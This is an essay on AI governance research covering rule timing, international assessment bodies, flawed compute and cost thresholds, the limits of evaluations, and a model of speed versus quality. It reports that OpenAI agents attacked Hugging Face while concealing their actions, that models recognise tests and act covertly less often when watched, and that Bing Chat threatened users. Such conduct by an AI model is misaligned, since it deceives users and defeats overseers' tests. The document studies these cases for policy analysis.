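Suppose transformative AI arrives in January 2032 and the research behind a rule takes a year. If the rule then took 22 months, as New York's RAISE Act did, the research could start as late as March 2029. If it took 51 months, as the EU's duties for general-purpose models did, the research would have to start by October 2026. Ord's advice to postpone specific research would then be wrong for the slower rule, though it might still be right for the faster one.

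Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a research organisation has to prepare for several possible dates. It has some reason to prioritise the early ones, because other people will have plenty of time to do the work today's researchers neglect if the technology is 30 years away, but not if it is five. However, an organisation that assumed five years and exhausted its staff and reputation would be of little use if the technology took 15.

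### Whether timeliness matters to policymakers

Researchers often hear that their work arrived too late to be useful, and systematic reviews support the complaint to some extent. *Health Policy-Makers' Perceptions of Their Use of Evidence* (Innvær et al., 2002) combined 24 studies based on interviews with more than 2,000 policymakers. Interviewees in 13 of the studies said that timely, relevant research helped them use evidence, and personal contact with researchers also came up in 13. *A Systematic Review of Barriers to and Facilitators of the Use of Evidence by Policymakers* (Oliver et al., 2014) added 145 newer studies. Late research was among the most common barriers, along with poor access to good, relevant work. The most common aids were collaboration and better relationships between researchers and policymakers.

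Most of these studies recorded what people said influenced them. An official who disliked a finding may tell the researcher that it came too late, because that is more polite than calling it unconvincing. The reviews also count how many studies mention a factor, which is weak evidence of how large its effect is. Most of the evidence comes from health, where officials usually have many more trials and established experts to consult than officials working on AI do.

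Better evidence exists on whether research changes policy at all. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. So findings can affect decisions just by reaching the right person, at least when the policy is cheap and simple.

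DellaVigna and colleagues, in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 73 trials in which American cities had tested small changes to their letters and messages. The cities later adopted about 27% of the changes. The strength of the evidence made little difference. A city was much more likely to adopt a change to a letter it already sent (67%) than to start sending a new one (12%). In a similar case in AI governance, the EU could add rules for general-purpose models fairly quickly because it already had an unfinished bill to put them in.

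Neither study varied when the research arrived, so the effect of timeliness remains largely unmeasured. The way legislatures work suggests that the effect comes in jumps. If a legislature considers new proposals once a year, finishing the research a month sooner changes nothing in 11 cases out of 12 and saves a whole year in the other. The average gain is still one month, but a research team that knows the legislature's calendar can do better by planning to finish just before the deadline.

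### Where the time goes

Academic publishing is slow compared with recent AI lawmaking. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals*, found that the average time from submission to publication ranged from about 9 months in chemistry to about 18 in business and economics. California took only 23 months to go from the first version of SB 1047 to duties in force under SB 53. A relevant economics paper submitted the day SB 1047 appeared might have been published only shortly before the governor signed SB 53.

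AI governance researchers avoid much of this delay by posting drafts online or publishing through think tanks, so readers often see work before any reviewer has checked it. *Advanced AI Governance* covers reports and web forums as well as journals for this reason. Maas says that a significant portion of the key work is unpublished, and he estimates that his review captures at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions. Insiders get private drafts quickly, but outsiders can waste months repeating work they haven't seen.

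AI tools can speed up some of the reading. In 2025 the British government used one, called Consult, to sort more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and said the results were nearly identical to those of human officials. AI agents also did much of the reading in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though not very reliably.

If reading and drafting take 40% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% as long as before, because interviews, negotiations between authors, and review by people who might object are no faster. Training may also suffer. A junior researcher who lets a model summarise the literature will know less of it when a minister asks an unexpected question. If Dafoe is right about where the value lies, that loss could cancel a large gain in writing speed.

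### Bodies that pool the evidence

Governments have set up several bodies so that no government has to assess the evidence on AI alone. The oldest is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues write under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups, but the writers decide what to publish. The report contains no policy recommendations.

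This process takes about a year. Planning for the February 2026 edition began in February 2025, a month after the first edition came out. Over roughly the same period, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that threefold growth continued, a figure correct at publication would be too low by a factor of three when the next edition appeared. An update halfway through the year would limit the error to a factor of about 1.7.

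The team added updates in 2025 because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, the International AI Safety Report (2025) said in a press release. It published the *First key update* (2025), on capabilities, on October 15 and the *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management, on November 25. Policymakers received nothing new from the team for almost nine months, and then received three documents, the two updates and the second edition, in less than four months. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview on the day of the second edition, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

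The United Nations created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members first met on March 3, 2026, and published their findings on July 1, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Four days after the Geneva meeting ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, so on that schedule governments would have waited about ten months for its view of the attack.

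The panel avoided this wait by publishing a short brief on September 21, two months after OpenAI admitted its part. It released the text before editing so that world leaders gathering in New York could use it. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Two months is quick for 40 people from every region of the world, and it shows that a large body can respond to events when governments don't have to approve its text.

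The third body does more practical work. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of their AI safety institutes, which are government offices that test advanced models. At the launch, the American standards agency NIST announced the results of a first joint testing exercise. In December 2025, members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and chose Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

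In July 2026, 20 months after the launch, the network completed its first guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the guidance covers how to choose tests, how to get a model to show its full ability, and how to make results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores just by giving it different amounts of time to think. If they don't record such settings, a government can't tell whether one version of a model is really more dangerous than another.

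The French institute also advised evaluators with little time or money to identify, before starting, which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Researchers who write about policy could do the same.

However skilled its testers are, the network depends on governments letting companies share their models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that in autumn 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute early access to new models, and that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited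 the Telegraph. LBC attributed the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

### Duplication, shared mistakes and slow agreement

More coordination would save some effort. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, complains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that several international assessments have been proceeding largely in isolation from one another. She mentions the International AI Safety Report, a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, and a forthcoming report from the Global South. She wants the UN's meetings to connect these efforts and the testing institutes to work with the UN panel.

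Some duplication is useful, however, because a second team may notice what the first one missed. If two teams each have a 20% chance of overlooking an important risk, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is only 4%. Merging them would raise that chance to 20%, although it would save money for other research. When the teams share sources, methods or members, their mistakes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both overlook the risk is 12%, so adding the second team reduces the chance of missing it by half as much as it would if their mistakes were independent.

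The bodies that assess AI share quite a few people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, also belong to the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Cuéllar was one of its informal reviewers. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a legislator has some extra reason to believe it, but much less than if they shared no people. AI tools could make the bodies' conclusions more correlated, since researchers who rely on the same model to search the literature will tend to miss the same papers.

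The International AI Safety Report includes critics. Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, although both think governments should treat AI as a normal technology. Their presence makes it less likely that everyone involved has made the same mistake, but it can also slow agreement or push the writers towards statements vague enough for everybody to accept.

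Agreement is slowest when governments have to approve the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks government delegates to approve the summaries of its reports line by line, and its last full assessment round took more than seven years. In return, governments find it hard to dispute a summary that their own delegates accepted. The UN's AI panel has chosen to move faster, without anyone at the UN reviewing or approving its findings. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. In his view, a body that loses this balance also loses its authority.

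Some kinds of work should probably be coordinated much more than others. Institutes gain a great deal from agreeing on common testing methods, which save effort and make results comparable. Judgements about which risks matter most benefit more from separate teams. Detailed proposals don't need international agreement at the start, because a single legislature can try one and others can copy it if it works.

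Few of the international bodies produce such proposals. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both avoid recommending policies, so most of what they write is problem-clarifying research in Maas's sense. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the UN panel counted dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI systems, but found that they were fragmented and that their effectiveness was rarely measured. California's experts could be more specific because they were advising a single government, which had asked them what to do.

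## What makes governance research reliable or misleading

The quality of research meant to guide a decision depends largely on what the decision-maker needs from it. Suppose a ministry is considering a ban on releasing AI models that could help an amateur make a pathogen. It needs an accurate account of the risk, including whether amateurs could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. It needs a trigger for the ban that an inspector can measure before a model is released. The remedy, perhaps a filter that blocks certain answers, has to withstand attempts to bypass it. The ministry also needs a rough idea of what the rule would cost and how much it would hinder biologists who want the same answers for legitimate reasons. Finally, it needs to know what evidence would change the advice, so that it can tell when to tighten or repeal the rule.

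A study can do well on most of these and still mislead. So far, proposals about AI have gone wrong most visibly in the trigger.

### How a rule comes to miss its target

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between what a rule says and the risk lawmakers wanted it to reduce. It tends to happen in stages. Lawmakers begin with a goal, such as a park where children can play safely. Nobody can enforce safety directly, so they choose a *proxy*, something easier to observe that usually goes along with the danger. In this example they choose vehicles, then write a rule banning vehicles from the park.

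Legal philosophers have argued about this rule for decades. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses it to show that problems start immediately, because officials have to decide what counts as a vehicle. A bicycle or an ambulance might. In the last stage, the technology changes while the rule stays the same. For example, a delivery drone can hurt a child but may not count as a vehicle.

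The article suggests that lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by using a more detailed term or stating the rule's purpose. Detail also has a drawback, because a list of banned machines is clearer today than the word "vehicle" but will probably go out of date sooner.

### Home taping

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a finished example. Digital recorders alarmed record companies because they could copy a song repeatedly with almost no loss of quality. But Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) estimates that tens or possibly hundreds of millions of people already had a habit of home taping. Congress did not want to expose them all to lawsuits, so it allowed home taping and imposed a charge of 2% of the price of a digital recorder and 3% of the price of blank media (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 101*). The money goes to musicians, songwriters and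 record companies. The law also required recorders to include a system that limited copies of copies.

The definition of a recorder relied on a proxy. A machine counted only if its recording function was mainly for copying music, so computers did not count.

Six years later, Diamond Multimedia was selling the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record industry's trade association sued and lost on appeal. Judge O'Scannlain (1999) wrote in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the Rio copied from hard drives, which hold programs as well as songs and so were not the kind of music recording the Act covered. A lower court had feared that any device could then avoid the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought the Act "seems to have been expressly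 designed to create this loophole". A later court applied the same reading to hard drives in cars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*.

The ruling complicates Winter and Bullock's account of the Act as a failed prediction. According to the Senate's report on the bill, a typical personal computer would fall outside it, so Congress had considered computers and chosen to exempt them. It did not foresee that compression would shrink music files to a twelfth of their size and the internet would carry them, until computers became the usual way to copy music.

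No adviser in 1992 could reasonably have predicted all of that. But an adviser could have told Congress to measure every year or two what share of home copying was done on exempt machines, and to reopen the law if that share passed a fixed level. That would have been cheap, and it didn't require knowing what the next machine would be.

### Training compute and training cost

Laws on advanced AI need a way to pick out the few models that might be dangerous. Most use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Compute was an attractive proxy because more of it had predictably produced better models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that officials can also count compute, detect it and deny people access to it, since only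 a few companies make the chips. The same paper warns that companies don't always disclose the exact figure, or even track it.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covers a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the dollar threshold to reassure startups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog on technology law, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the dollar threshold, which would only have risen with inflation.

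In January 2025, four months after the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. It had trained R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Winter and Bullock conclude that R1 would have made the $100 million line more or less obsolete within months.

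The DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as the report itself says, and covers only V3, so it is not the full price of building such a model, though people often quote it that way. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at about $294,000, again counting only computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose developers publish nearly everything about it, and they preferred to report how long each stage took. By the same kind of calculation, their largest model would have cost $2.75 million, but that doesn't count research ideas that might have lengthened the work, and the later stages needed repeated experiments to find good settings.

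For SB 1047, however, the narrow DeepSeek figure is roughly the right one, because the bill counted the computing used to train a particular model and ignored the research programme behind it. The figure therefore gives a fair idea of whether the law would have applied, though it is a poor guide to what a new company would have to spend.

V3 would have fallen below a compute threshold as well as the dollar one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that its training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

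| SB 1047's test | Line | DeepSeek-V3 | Could the agency have changed the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | About 2.9 × 10²⁴, or one thirty-fourth of the line | Yes, from 2027 |
| Training cost | $100 million | About $5.6 million, or one eighteenth of the line | No |

At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $190 million. In early 2025, the compute threshold was therefore harder to reach than the dollar threshold, and that would have reversed only after the price of computing fell by about half. An agency that lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁴ operations in 2027 would still have missed V3, because the legislature had fixed the dollar threshold in statute. Winter and Bullock's remedy, letting a regulator write and update the definition, would have had to cover both thresholds.

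It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have missed any dangerous models. The bill was about mass casualties and similar disasters, so its threshold was misspecified if it left out models that could cause them. R1 was cheap and capable, but nobody showed that it could cause harm on that scale. However, it came close to the leading models at a small fraction of the threshold, so a future dangerous model might also fall below it.

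The other difficulty is that thresholds count the operations used to train a model, but a finished model also does better with more computing power for each question. It can reason at length, or try many answers and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the threshold rules of the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that none imposes duties based on run-time computing. As an illustration, he suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer. But the effect has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much run-time computing might waste most of it.

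The same paper offers a repair. The law could cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, and also any model above about 10²⁴ whose developer has trained it to make good use of long reasoning. R1 would have fallen under the second part. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined score instead:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute).

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in run-time computing counts as much as a tenfold increase in training computing. But someone has to choose b, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that researchers know much less about how run-time computing improves performance than about how training does. Several users can also unknowingly split the work, or store a result that took a great deal of computing and reuse it with almost no further computing. The developer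 usually can't tell at release how much computing each customer will use.

A rough proxy may still be good enough for some purposes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registering a model with the government, since a harmless model above the threshold only means some paperwork for its developer. The paper adds that there may be no better proxy until governments can assess AI models well themselves. This seems right about harmless models above a threshold, but the argument is weaker for dangerous models below it, which DeepSeek made the greater worry. A compute threshold is probably a reasonable way to decide whom to ask for information, but a poor basis for deciding which models are safe.

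### What tests can tell a regulator

The obvious alternative is to test each model for the dangerous ability itself, though a test score is also a proxy and may not match the risk in several ways.

Tests of AI models can become too easy within a few years. GPQA is a set of science questions that people struggle to answer even with a search engine. GPT-4 got about 39% of them right in 2023, and by late 2025 the best models scored above 90% on the hardest part of the test. That part has only 198 questions, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way. A gap between 91% and 94% is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Many researchers don't report such margins. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. If a law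 takes effect when one model "outperforms" another on a test, chance could determine whether it applies.

Tests may also measure something other than what their names suggest. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which many tests meant to show how harmless a model is mostly reflected its general capability. A developer could appear to improve safety on such tests just by building a more capable model.

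High scores don't always carry over to real use. In another 2025 study, of 1,298 people in Britain, Bean and different colleagues tested language models on medical cases. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be easier to use, but a regulator who had seen only the first number would have badly overestimated what the public could do with them. Test scores might also overstate what a novice could do with a model's answers about pathogens.

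Those results would lead a government to overestimate a model, but other problems lead it to underestimate one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that a new kind of training had cut the model o3's rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

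A bare test score is hard to use without knowing how the testers got it, because the errors run in both directions and an official can't allow for them with a safety margin. Often only the developer knows how the score was produced. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it is, even if every version is equally good. Stanford researchers who grade AI developers on how much they disclose gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some of the questions in between.

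Companies can also keep quiet about failures. Casper and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers learned little.

### The dispute over evidence standards

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he held that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that demands for more of it often serve to delay action. They print three similar-sounding passages without attribution and invite readers to guess the sources. The passages come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

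The comparison with tobacco companies is effective rhetoric but fairly weak evidence. Their plea for more research was dishonest because the research already existed, but the same plea can be sincere when it doesn't. People are also more likely to remember calls for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be real than about dangers that never appeared.

Their argument about bias is stronger. The available evidence is a biased sample, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can measure. A danger without precedent leaves no record until it strikes. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A craft with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time, so the good record was only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

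Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, incident reports and outside risk assessments produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and count nine that the EU had fully adopted by February 2025 and one that the United States had, an AI safety institute. California has since adopted several in SB 53.

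They think voluntary disclosure is unlikely to fill the gap, because a careful company has a reason not to write its worries down. They quote legal advice warning engineers that a jury may end up reading an email about a design flaw. If the law requires every developer to document risks, developers can no longer protect themselves by leaving those risks out of their records.

Opponents of early regulation worry about bad rules that nobody can remove. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, told the White House that governments should keep the "option value" of waiting by applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence. A Lawfare article argues that premature regulation does more damage than continued study. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further, arguing that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves.

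The evidence dilemma is that acting early and waiting both carry risks. Which is better depends largely on how hard the particular rule would be to reverse. ICLE's argument that waiting has option value is good against a licensing scheme that companies reorganise themselves around. It is weaker against a duty to report accidents, which a legislature could repeal without much loss, and waiting has no option value if nothing is being learned in the meantime. Still, process rules such as reporting duties also need definitions and thresholds, which can be wrong, and a regulator without the staff to read the reports will learn nothing from them. Opponents also fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it will do so only if what companies disclose persuades people, as evidence should.

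The two camps disagree less than they appear to. One of the main targets of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. In 2025 most of them published an article in *Science* with nearly the same title. The *Science* article's authors, as listed in the references of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), include all three leaders of California's expert group and both lead writers of its report. The law that drew on that report consists almost entirely of process rules. The two camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it forbids something.

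### Who pays for the research

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta and the other four had co-founded companies. The article later gained a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

Research on other industries has linked studies' conclusions to their funding. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 had authors with links to tobacco companies. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. A sponsor can get the same effect by choosing whom to fund and which questions to ask, so neither result shows that anyone lied.

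AI research depends heavily on the companies it might help to regulate. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

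Funding can also bias research toward alarm. Much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI relies on a few philanthropic funders, the largest of which has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. These funders were worried about the risk before they paid for the research, and a researcher who concluded that the danger was small might reasonably expect more trouble getting the next grant. No one seems to have measured this effect in AI governance the way Barnes and Bero measured the effect of tobacco money. Until someone does, a reader should discount surprising reassurance from a company and surprising alarm from a group that exists to prevent catastrophe.

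Complete independence also has a drawback, because outsiders rarely see the best evidence. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI gave them access.

### Whether the usual checks work

Ordinary peer review catches fewer errors than people tend to assume. Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to medical reviewers, who found fewer than three on average.

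Repeating the analysis is a better check where there is data. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) rechecked 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share their data. They could reproduce most of the results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Much governance research can't be checked this way because it contains no data, only arguments and judgements.

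Researchers can check even judgements to some extent. Ansari used a four-point scale to rate how ready for use 20 ways of governing AI at run time were, and asked a second person to rate seven of them independently. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the others. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, their ratings scored 0.74 if small differences count for little and 0.53 if all differences count equally. Ansari reports both numbers and warns against relying on so small a sample. The result shows that two people can apply his scale in much the same way, though both could be wrong about the technology. Such checks are unfortunately rare, even though they take very little time.

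*Adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, had disappointing results when it was tried on AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics read and argue together for about eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic at 0.12%. But the discussion did help to locate the disagreement. The two groups expected fairly similar things by 2030 and disagreed mainly about the longer term, so events in the next few years may not show policymakers which group is right.

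Readers can at least check published forecasts against what happened. In a 2022 tournament, the same institute asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on AI gave this an 8.6% chance, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The usual score for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 here because the event happened. The experts therefore score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the forecasters 0.95, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

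One question proves little, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. Anyone who had planned around their forecasts would have expected more time than there was. The forecasts were still useful because they were specific enough for people to see that they were wrong, and in which direction. A vague claim that AI "may advance rapidly" can't be checked this way. Scoring forecasts works much less well for the risks that matter most. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so accurate short-term forecasts are not yet a reason to trust someone's view of the next 75 years.

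## What a year of speed or a gain in quality is worth

AI policy researchers often have to choose between publishing a proposal soon and spending longer on it, for instance by asking its opponents to look for flaws. A small model shows what the choice depends on. All its inputs are illustrative, though forecasts of AI progress give a rough range for one of them.

### A small model

Let P be the chance that a working regime exists before transformative AI arrives, and let r be the number of percentage points by which that regime would cut the risk of catastrophe. The model assumes that a regime that comes too late does no good, so the expected benefit is

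V = P × r.

If P is 50% and the regime would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, then r is 2 percentage points and V is 1 percentage point.

Having the regime ready a year earlier helps only if AI would otherwise have arrived during that year. If AI comes later, the regime would have been in time anyway, and if AI comes sooner, even the earlier regime is too late. Being ready d years earlier therefore adds about

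d × f × r,

where f is the chance, judged today, that AI arrives in any one year around the readiness date. If f is 8%, a year gained adds 0.16 points.

Faster research doesn't always bring the readiness date forward, because politicians also have to be willing to act:

readiness date = the later of (research is usable, politicians are willing) + implementation time.

If researchers finish in 2029 but a bill has no majority until 2031, finishing in 2028 gains nothing. If research finishes after there is a majority 30% of the time, a year of faster research adds at most 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05 points. It adds less if the research would have finished only a few months after there was a majority, because working faster can then save only those months.

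Nobody has measured how often missing research delays a rule. The model also treats research and political willingness as separate, although research sometimes makes politicians more willing to act, as California's expert report apparently did. Such research is worth more than the 0.05 implies.

Better research can also raise r. If the rule cuts the risk by 3 points instead of 2, V rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. That is about three times as much as a year of earlier readiness adds and ten times as much as a year of faster research. The better rule is worth waiting for as long as

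(P − d × f) × 3 > P × 2,

which allows a delay of up to about two years.

These results change a great deal if AI is likely to arrive sooner. Suppose P is only 25% and f is also 25%.

| Change | Slower arrival (P = 50%, f = 8%) | Faster arrival (P = 25%, f = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regime ready a year earlier | 0.16 points | 0.5 points |
| Research finished a year earlier | At most 0.05 points | At most 0.15 points |
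| r raised from 2 to 3 | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| Longest delay worth accepting for that rise in r | About 2 years | 4 months |

In the faster case, a year of speed is worth twice as much as the gain in quality, but only if the whole regime is ready a year earlier. A year saved on research alone is worth less than the gain in quality unless research finishes last more than half the time. So if AI may come soon, the best places to save time are probably hiring and rulemaking, and researchers should be more reluctant than officials to sacrifice quality for speed.

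The comparison slightly overstates the value of quality relative to speed, because legislators don't adopt everything researchers recommend, as SB 53 showed. If legislators adopt only half of an improvement, the gain in quality is worth 0.125 points in the faster case, slightly less than the most that a year of faster research could add.

Raising r by half would also be a large gain from one more year's work. In the slower case, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises r by about 0.4 points, or nearly a fifth. In the faster case, no improvement could make up for the delay, because the chance of being ready in time would fall to zero.

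A regime can also make things worse, in which case r is negative. A law that required more tests without safe containment might have this effect. If r is −1, having the regime ready a year earlier does harm, so someone who expects early rules to do harm should prefer that they come later.

Usually nobody knows in advance which sort of rule a proposal will be. Suppose it has a 75% chance of cutting the risk by 3 points and a 25% chance of raising it by 1, so that r is 2 on average. If reviewers caught and dropped every bad version, r would rise to 2.25, and if they also replaced each with a good version, it would rise to 3. Much of the value of careful research may come from catching rules that would have backfired.

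### How soon forecasters expect arrival

The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the fast end of the range. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

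In November, the group made a bolder forecast about a harder task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

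They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, whose researchers had studied from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up work there. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

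The scenario had looked too fast until then. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. Both results could be right, because those measures cover much more than AI's effect on AI research. But a forecast that changes this much in a few months may change again, and the group says it published the November update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

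Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

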